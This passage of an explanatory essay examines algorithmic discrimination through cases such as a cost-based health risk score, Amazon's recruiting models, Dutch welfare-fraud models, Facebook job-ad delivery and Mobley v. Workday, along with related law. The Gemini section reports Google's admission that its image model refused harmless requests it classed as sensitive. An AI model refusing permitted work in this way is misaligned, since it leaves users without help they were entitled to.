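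Developers can find out much more about how a model behaves than they know about why it behaves that way. They can include a careers page in their tests without understanding why it changes the model's decisions. If they find a gap, they can try to edit the model and measure the result. An employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations, so it depends on the developer to do so.

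## Investigations of systems in use

Researchers can experiment with their own models and fictitious job applicants, but they have to investigate a system in use to learn what a particular organisation decided and whom its decisions affected. They rarely get the chance, because organisations seldom share a working model, its training data and its results with outsiders.

The systems that become public knowledge are mostly ones that went wrong. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) compares cases from several countries and acknowledges that selecting from known cases favours harms exposed by lawsuits or investigations. Equally harmful systems may remain hidden. Cases can therefore show that a cause of discrimination operates in practice, but not how common it is. A well-documented case can still help to separate what people chose from what the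 model learned, and show who could explain the result and whether anyone corrected it.

### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

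The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

The model did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate how ill black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs,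 including difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices.

The researchers then trained three models of their own with the same method and patients, changing only the label. "Avoidable cost" in the table means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The last two columns show what share of all the patients' spending and illness came from the highest-scoring 3%.

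| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group. The study's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. None of the models they trained came close to that result.

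Doctors closed only a little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758:

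reduction = (48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 84%

This was the result of a test. The company and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

To explain and reduce the gap, the researchers had to know what the model predicted and have medical records to compare with its scores, but nobody needed to understand how the model combined its inputs. The manufacturer evidently had suitable records too, so it could have made the same comparison earlier.

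The whole industry used cost as a label, so prejudice among one company's staff is an unlikely explanation. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar models. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. But because cost was so commonly used, a company could follow good practice without ever asking whether equally ill patients received equal scores. As in the interviews with data scientists, developers had substituted an easily obtained outcome for one that was hard to define.

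### Amazon's recruiting models

Amazon's abandoned recruiting software is one of the most familiar examples of a model that learned to discriminate, but little public evidence about it exists. Nearly all of it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article whose main sources are five unnamed people familiar with the project.

According to these people, a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and created 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models rated applicants from one to five stars, using some 50,000 terms that had appeared in past candidates' résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One person said the models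 also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin attributes the bias to ten years of résumés that had come mostly from men. Whether this is enough to explain the bias depends on what the models predicted, which the article does not specify. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, Amazon had hired 10% of each group, and the developers had trained a model to predict who was hired. The word "women's" would not help the model predict hiring, even though few women had applied. A penalty for the word would suggest that recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than men.

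If the developers instead trained the model to score people by their resemblance to past applicants, a word that men rarely used would lower the score even if the recruiters had been fair. The bias would then come from the developers' decision to reward resemblance. Dastin's account fits either possibility, so it does not establish how much of the blame belonged to the recruiters and how much to the developers.

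Amazon's staff could evidently explain part of what the models had learned, because they found the offending terms and neutralised them. But they could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Bias carried by ordinary verbs would have been difficult to spot, since a developer reading a list of 50,000 terms has little reason to suspect "captured".

Dastin's sources also said that Amazon's hiring tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The case is therefore weak evidence that the company sacrificed a useful product for fairness. Later accounts often simplify the ending. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company gave up because it could not rule out further discrimination.

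It is also unclear whether the software harmed anyone. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations. No outsider has published a test of the models, so it is not known how large the penalties were or whether they kept a particular woman from getting an interview.

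### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists had far better access in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Officials might check their bank statements or visit their homes, where officials reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

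Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the investigative newsroom spent nearly two years obtaining the system. The newsroom had contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this level of access. The city handed over the code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of the data instead, and the reporters discovered that the chart file also contained the underlying records, without names or addresses.

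The developers had given the model 315 inputs, including age, sex, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. They trained it on past investigations, labelling each person by whether investigators had found a violation. The label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. The model combined 500 decision trees, too many for a person to follow.

Lighthouse Reports used the training records to run paired audits on the model. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. A profile that combined several characteristics of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as the opposite profile to be rated high-risk.

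Some of these effects followed from visible choices, such as the decision to include sex and language as inputs. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. The model also learned patterns from data that could not support them. Age was by far its most important input, and being young raised a person's score, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Past investigations had also followed anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, so the model could have learned where officials had looked for violations.

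The city's code included a test for unequal flagging by sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used it. Officials also admitted that they did not understand "0", a common value in the language data. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random, and an outside expert who reviewed its performance curve called it "essentially random guessing".

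Lighthouse did not have the labels, so it could not check whether the groups with higher scores had committed more violations or whether the model made more mistakes about them. The results show that sex and language affected the scores, but they do not show how many honest people the city investigated as a result.

Rotterdam never managed to repair the model. It told Lighthouse that other internal assessments had found similar bias and that it had changed the inputs four times before withdrawing the system in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, government-backed auditors had also objected that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. That secrecy would have made the system hard to challenge from outside, although reporters later found its main biases using only the model and some data.

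### Amsterdam's attempt to avoid the same mistakes

Amsterdam's officials knew about earlier Dutch failures and tried to do better. In 2019 they began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved further investigation. They hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with significant errors.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, its reporters requested records in January 2023, several months before the live pilot, and the city complied immediately. Earlier reporting had concentrated on what the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) calls "the worst-case deployments of this technology". Because reporters became interested in the Amsterdam project before its outcome was known, the case is less open to the objection that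 investigators hear only about failures.

The model used just 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reports that the city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project after being consulted.

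The team also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its criticism led the developers to reduce the number of inputs and drop age. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop it.

To measure fairness, the city compared how many people in each group the model would wrongly flag, as a share of everyone in that group. It chose this measure because a needless investigation could do serious harm. Other measures gave different answers for the first model:

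| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse in the first three rows. In the last row, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If the developers made the model flag fewer non-Dutch people, they could narrow the first three gaps but widen the last.

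When the city tested the first model on past applications, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women. Although the model had learned from past investigations, it had not simply copied the bias that the city found in its current staff.

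### Correcting the data and testing the result

The developers tried to correct the bias by giving some training examples more weight than others. Suppose that the data included 100 Western and 100 non-Western people, of whom 40 and 60 respectively had merited investigation. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as five-sixths of a person gives 50 in each group:

40 × 1.25 = 60 × 5/6 = 50

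The developers would do the reverse for people who had not merited investigation, so that nationality no longer predicted the label. In Amsterdam, this method almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not tested for.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations without becoming much better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them during the pilot, while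 the joint article describes a person reviewing the same applications.

Investigations probably increased because more than half of the people in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse concludes that the cutoff was too low for real applicants and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

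Chance may have contributed. If half the applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If both rates were doubled, the resulting gap would appear by chance only about one time in 30. The new applicants may also have differed from the people in the earlier data. The experiments on choosing among models had a similar difficulty, since the fairest model on one set of records was often not the fairest on another.

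Amsterdam is the strongest test of the claim that careless developers are to blame for bias. Its developers examined choices that Rotterdam had neglected, invited criticism and measured the results, yet their model was still biased. They had also chosen a model that people could read, so complexity does not explain the bias well either. They left some weaknesses, including a cutoff that did not suit the applicants and a label that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Better practice would have made these weaknesses easier to correct, but it would not have guaranteed equal treatment for the next group of applicants.

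The team limited the harm by continuing to test the model after it had passed its earlier checks, as did the official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, by ending the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Critics of the aim itself

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the team had applied every recommended safeguard to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He objected to judging people by data about past behaviour and doubted that reweighting could protect every combination of groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The Participation Council argued that a system that scrutinised every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

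A simple calculation supports the council's concern. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and that a model detects 70% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest:

correct flags = 30 × 0.70 = 21

wrongful flags = 970 × 0.10 = 97

About 82% of the people flagged would be honest. Smart Check looked for significant errors as well as fraud, so its share of wrongful flags should have been lower. But honest applicants would still bear this burden even if it fell equally on men and women, or on Dutch and non-Dutch people.

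On this view, the mistake was looking for suspicious applicants at all, a choice the data scientists inherited from the city's welfare policy. That would explain why their technical skill did not satisfy the critics, but not why the model's bias changed direction.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that ending it returned the city to caseworkers who were also biased. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not tried to correct systematically. According to the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said that the council had always maintained this. Her answer is consistent with the council's objection to treating applicants with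 suspicion, which applies to caseworkers as well.

De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a model could also miss some groups more often than others. But someone it selected by mistake might receive an unnecessary letter, whereas someone Smart Check selected by mistake could face questions about their bank account and a delay in payments they needed.

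### Who sees a job advert

Unlike the welfare departments, which wanted to single people out, an employer may want everyone to see a job advert and still reach mostly men. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advert for careers in science and technology that was explicitly meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women. According to a summary of the study by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business institute, the women who were expensive to reach were aged 25 to 34.

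Suppose that showing the advert costs one cent for a man and two cents for a woman. If an employer divides $100 equally between the sexes, it buys 5,000 views by men and 2,500 by women. If software spends the same $100 to maximise the number of views, it buys 10,000 by men and none by women. For this to happen, the developers only have to make the software buy the cheapest views in a market where prices differ by sex. Nobody has to choose men, and the software does not have to learn anything about which sex is better at science.

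Factors other than price also affect who sees an advert. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to find out how the platform decided who would see them. They found a price effect, with the audience for one advert going from more than 55% male on a very low budget to less than 45% male on a high one. They then kept the budget and the intended audience the same and changed the advert's content.

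In one test, researchers advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook, using five different pictures for each. They ran the adverts at the same time, with the same bids and target audience, and asked Facebook to seek clicks. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi drivers an audience that was 75% black. All the adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers, so differences in price could not explain these results.

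The researchers also tested whether Facebook was responding to users' reactions or had already predicted them from the image. They made stereotypically male and female images so transparent that people saw only a blank white square, although software could still read the image. When they aimed adverts with these images at all American users, the "male" images reached an audience that was about 60% male and the "female" images reached an audience that was about 45% male. The visible versions had similar results. Users could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

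In this case the advertisers had chosen a broad audience, and Facebook had chosen to show people adverts they seemed likely to respond to. The model had probably learned to associate certain pictures with certain types of user, but outsiders could not inspect it to confirm this. Facebook's reports showed advertisers the sex of their audience but not its race, which Ali and colleagues worked out with the help of voter records. A woman who wanted a lumber job would not know that she had missed an advert for one.

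Ali and colleagues do not treat every difference in audience as discrimination. Showing a cosmetics advert to more women than men may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break the law. A similar skew in job adverts is more serious because it affects people's access to work. The researchers tested only their own adverts, so they could not say how Facebook delivered employment adverts in general.

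In a legal settlement, Facebook had by then agreed to stop advertisers from selecting people by age or sex for job, housing and credit adverts, but this would not have solved the problem. Ali and colleagues warned that advertisers would then choose broader audiences, leaving more of the selection to Facebook. They suggested that the platform could turn off its predictions for such adverts or move the adverts to a separate listings page. Turning off the predictions would leave the price effect in place. Both studies date from 2019, so neither is evidence of how the platforms deliver job adverts in 2026.

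### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and apparently refused to show white people. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launch.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation for the errors in Gemini's image generation. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world might not want every football player or dog walker to have the same ethnicity. The adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it classified as sensitive.

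The explanation combines a deliberate choice with learned behaviour. Google's staff chose to vary the people in the pictures, but did not limit this to requests that left ethnicity open. A request for a person walking a dog leaves it open, a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" states it, and a request for a Viking implies it. An adjustment that affects all three in the same way will improve some pictures and spoil others. According to Raghavan, nobody at Google had wanted the excessive caution.

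Researchers who found that language models favoured women and minority applicants suggested that developers might have overcorrected for earlier bias, but they did not test this explanation. Gemini's developer confirmed that it had overcorrected in the model's image generator. This makes overcorrection a more credible explanation for other systems, although a fault in image generation is weak evidence of how a different model ranks résumés.

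Raghavan denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group. He was a senior executive defending a product, so his statement cannot rule out that some employees were indifferent to how the feature treated white people. But an intention to show more variety is enough to explain the historical pictures, without any hostility. Google is still responsible because the failure was foreseeable. Developers could have tested for it without understanding the model's internals, by requesting pictures of Vikings, or of the same scene with a black teacher and then a white one.

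Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. By August 2025 the app was producing pictures of people again. *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025), which announced a new image model, included a picture of a blonde woman in a bullfighter's costume. It did not discuss the earlier fault, so readers cannot tell from it whether Google had narrowed the original adjustment, retrained the model or replaced both.

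## Court cases, regulation and public judgments of blame

Google could choose how to explain Gemini's pictures, but a company sued by an applicant has to answer a specific legal claim. The type of claim determines whether anyone needs to know where a bias came from.

### Intent and effect in court

When Congress passed Title VII in 1964, it did not specify what a claimant would have to prove. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, explains that the Supreme Court later established two tests. Disparate impact claims grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which set a test close to strict liability, under which people are liable for harm they cause even if they did not intend it and took care to avoid it. Disparate treatment claims grew out of *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), which set a test for intent.

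A disparate-treatment claim requires someone to whom a court can attribute discriminatory intent. An applicant whom the retail chain's model scored lower for living far from the store would have such a claim if she could prove that a developer chose punctuality as the outcome in order to exclude immigrants. She would probably not have one if the developer never examined the choice, or if the model learned the penalty from managers' ratings. A disparate-impact claim is possible in all three cases.

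A disparate-treatment claim does not always require hostility, so a model that uses sex as an input creates legal risk even if its developers only wanted accuracy. It is less clear how this applies to a language model that responds to the sex suggested by a name, because nobody instructed the model to classify anyone.

Impact claims usually begin with statistics. Federal hiring guidelines, which the EEOC now plans to rescind, contain a "four-fifths rule". It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most successful group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The imaginary hiring model that selected 45% of men and 40% of women would pass:

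0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89

That model chose women more or less at random, so the rule can miss a serious fault. Páez reports that some vendors make sure their models meet the rule, which means their customers do not have to justify the results.

An employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity, and the applicant must then show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Páez cites research finding that, in selected years between 1983 and 2002, claimants won 25.1% of disparate-impact cases in federal district courts and 19.2% on appeal. These cases predate machine learning, and without the corresponding figures for disparate-treatment cases, they cannot show which kind of claim is harder to win.

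Courts had trouble finding intent long before employers used models. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily hard to tell whether anyone has discriminated. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) argues that the problems posed by computational decision-makers closely resemble the institutional discrimination that the law had already evolved to address. On that view, a court can treat a biased model much as it would a biased promotion exam.

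### How unintended discrimination escapes the law

In 2016, Barocas and Selbst thought that most discrimination by machine-learning models was unintentional, which ruled out most disparate treatment claims, and that its source could be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court. Disparate treatment claims might also miss intentional discrimination. An employer that wanted to exclude a group could mislabel examples or collect too little information about the group's members, and the result would look the same as an accident.

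Barocas and Selbst also saw a weakness in impact claims. An employer can often defend a practice by showing that it predicts how well people will do the job, and these models are built to predict. If the retail chain's managers underrated immigrants, a model trained on their ratings would predict those ratings accurately, and the chain could offer that accuracy as evidence that the model was related to the job. An applicant would have to challenge the ratings themselves, which she has probably never seen.

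She would also struggle to prove that a better model existed. Researchers have since shown that equally accurate but fairer models are often available, which strengthens her argument in principle, but finding one requires the training data and permission to experiment. Páez adds that an employer that rents a model may be unable to alter it, so the employer may not have been in a position to accept or refuse the alternative.

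Barocas and Selbst doubt that new rules would easily solve the problem, because lawyers disagree about the purpose of discrimination law. They describe a tension between anticlassification, the view that organisations should not sort people by protected attributes, and antisubordination, the view that the law should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups in a lower position. Giving each group its own cutoff would violate anticlassification, though in some cases it would serve antisubordination. A developer who wants to correct a biased model may therefore need to know which aim a court will put first.

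### Negligence as a third test

Páez proposes that courts treat algorithmic discrimination as negligence. Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The legal scholar David Oppenheimer argued in 1993 that an employer is negligent if it fails to use the least discriminatory practice that would serve its business. Under this test, an employer can be liable without being prejudiced, but not if it took proper care.

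If nobody can explain how a model arrives at its outputs, an employer can argue that it could not have foreseen a particular mistake. Páez answers that people have documented so many biased hiring tools that discrimination is now "foreseeable by default". He would therefore require the employer to produce evidence of its efforts to avoid bias. An applicant could prove a breach of duty by showing that the employer had taken no precautions.

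The evidence would come from reports on each model's purpose, data, performance and uses. Páez wants these reports to include a history of the problems in earlier versions. He compares the earlier versions to early drug trials, whose failures often go unpublished, so other researchers expose volunteers to similar compounds. He cites Amazon's recruiting models, which became public only through insiders, as an example of the same secrecy in software.

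The two Dutch welfare models show how the test might work outside employment. Rotterdam never ran its own check for unequal flagging, which looks like a plain failure of care. Amsterdam's repeated testing would give it a good defence, even though its model still treated some groups worse. A woman it wrongly flagged might therefore have no claim in negligence, whereas under a strict test only what happened to her would matter.

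Páez overstates his case when he writes that most algorithmic employment practices are discriminatory. The well-known examples are mostly systems that went wrong, and Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in some newer language models. He does not need so strong a premise. Employers can test for obvious gaps cheaply and hold the relevant records, which is enough reason to ask them what they checked.

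He is also unclear on how much care is enough. In one place the applicant wins by showing that there were no precautions at all, and in another the employer must have taken "every possible measure". A company could meet the first standard with a token audit, but hardly any company could meet the second. Testing can also make harm more foreseeable, because a company that finds a gap knows more about the danger than one that never looked.

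The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa would treat an employer's failure to audit and correct its hiring software as initial evidence of discriminatory intent. Páez prefers a standard of reasonable care, with voluntary industry standards from an independent certifier. In an earlier draft, Páez acknowledged that his approach would require new legislation. He also suggested that courts might one day regard a model as an employee with implicit bias whom the company had trained negligently, and hold the company responsible for that training.

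It is not obvious whose employee such a model would be if one company built it and another used it. Páez leaves open the question of vendors' liability, which is now the central issue in the most closely watched American case on hiring software.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022. He sued Workday on 21 February 2023. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs since 2018. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

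According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley alleged that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, not that it was his employer, and in July 2024 the federal district court in northern California let the case continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the claims left after two rounds of motions were all for disparate impact. Mobley can therefore win without showing that anyone at Workday disliked black, older or disabled people.

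On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* records that four more plaintiffs over 40 had joined Mobley. They said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview.

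Workday objected that it did not recommend applicants, that its customers did not all follow one policy, and that the applicants' qualifications differed too much. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the court concluded that the applicants' claims would "rise and fall together". The court identified the common policy as the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The legal standard at this stage is low, and the order allowed lawyers to notify other applicants without deciding whether the software had harmed anyone.

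In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) complained of "troubling delays" and asked whether the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to invest the resources the case required. Plaintiffs do not have to prove motive in a disparate-impact claim, but they still need data, experts and time to pursue one.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin sided with the plaintiffs on California law. Workday had argued that the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) did not apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she called this position "odd" at a hearing. She found that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient connection to California by saying that Workday designed, developed and operated the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues also report her ruling that Workday's liability under FEHA would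 not depend on its customers' liability. An agent is directly liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf".

In the same order, the court let one plaintiff argue that hiring software can screen out ill or disabled people through proxies, such as a period of medical leave. It threw out a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that treated Workday as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. The court was ruling on the complaint's allegations, so the order is not evidence that Workday's tools do any of these things.

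Courts also disagree on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age. Some federal appeals courts have read the Age Discrimination in Employment Act as giving that right only to employees. Judge Lin ruled that applicants have it too, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Who built the tools, and who decided

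On 10 November 2026 Workday filed a brief opposing a nationwide class and moved to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes from both filings. In the brief, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

It identifies three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer enables and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and the proposed classes cover applications to hundreds of employers over six years.

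If Workday's description is right, "the developer's bias" is too simple for this case. Suppose Spotlight gives an older applicant a low score and a recruiter rejects her. One group chose the training data and the label, Workday offered the feature for sale, an administrator at the employer turned it on and chose its settings, and the recruiter decided how far to trust the score. Each of them can blame someone else. The recruiter may not know what the score measures, and the people who built the feature may never learn whom the employer hired.

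When a vendor and an employer divide the work, each remains responsible for its own part. A company that sells a scoring tool can test whether older applicants get lower scores, even if customers make the final decisions. An employer can check what happens to its own applicants after it turns the tool on. But the division makes a single lawsuit harder to run, and Workday relies on this when it argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job.

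Workday also argues there is no evidence that its software scored most of the 15,000 applicants. Because applicants never see their scores, they would find this hard to rebut on their own. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If both statements are accurate, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in their evidence.

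Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Suppose that employers without the features interview four of every 100 older applicants, and employers with them interview two. Applicants would report 96 rejections in the first case and 98 in the second, which would feel much the same, although their chances of an interview had halved. The comparison does show that a long run of rejections does not by itself prove that the software caused them.

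No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the applicants would have to pursue the age claims individually if Judge Lin broke up the collective. Few people could afford to do that, especially when they might not have got the job anyway.

### What recent rules assume about the source of bias

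In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. Under the order, discrimination is mainly a matter of unequal treatment, and unequal results are weak grounds for liability. This definition would mostly exclude learned behaviour that nobody intended.

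Private claimants such as Mobley can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an order cannot repeal a statute. But they get less help from the government. The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024, and two years later the Justice Department turned against the agency's interpretation of disparate impact.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Under it, developers should not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Its examples include models that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Here the suspected source of bias is the developer's deliberate choice, although the political complaint is the reverse of earlier ones about developers. The word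 "intentionally" would exclude an unintended preference for female applicants that came from post-training, however large.

Colorado's legislature took a view closer to Páez's. The AI law it passed in 2024 required both developers and the organisations that use their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It defined discrimination to include unlawful impact as well as treatment. The law therefore targeted carelessness and did not require anyone to show that a particular person was prejudiced. In August 2025 legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, and a federal order that December criticised it on the ground that it might force models to produce false results.

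The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing developers' unexamined choices. It classes systems for selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Providers' data management must cover the relevant design choices, assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and possible biases. A developer who used medical spending to represent illness would have to record that assumption. Organisations that use the systems have separate duties, including human oversight and monitoring.

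These provisions would have helped with the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but are less well suited to a language model whose behaviour changes when an employer pastes in a careers page. Good documentation of the data would not reveal that problem, although testing might. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Legislators have been revising both this timetable and Colorado's, so older guides to either law may give the wrong dates.

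New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, regardless of the source of any disparity. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so a tool could pass even if it discriminated in the way that Mobley's fellow plaintiffs allege.

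According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, such as by saying that the model made the decision. The rule does not make it easier for applicants to prove discrimination.

### Whom people blame

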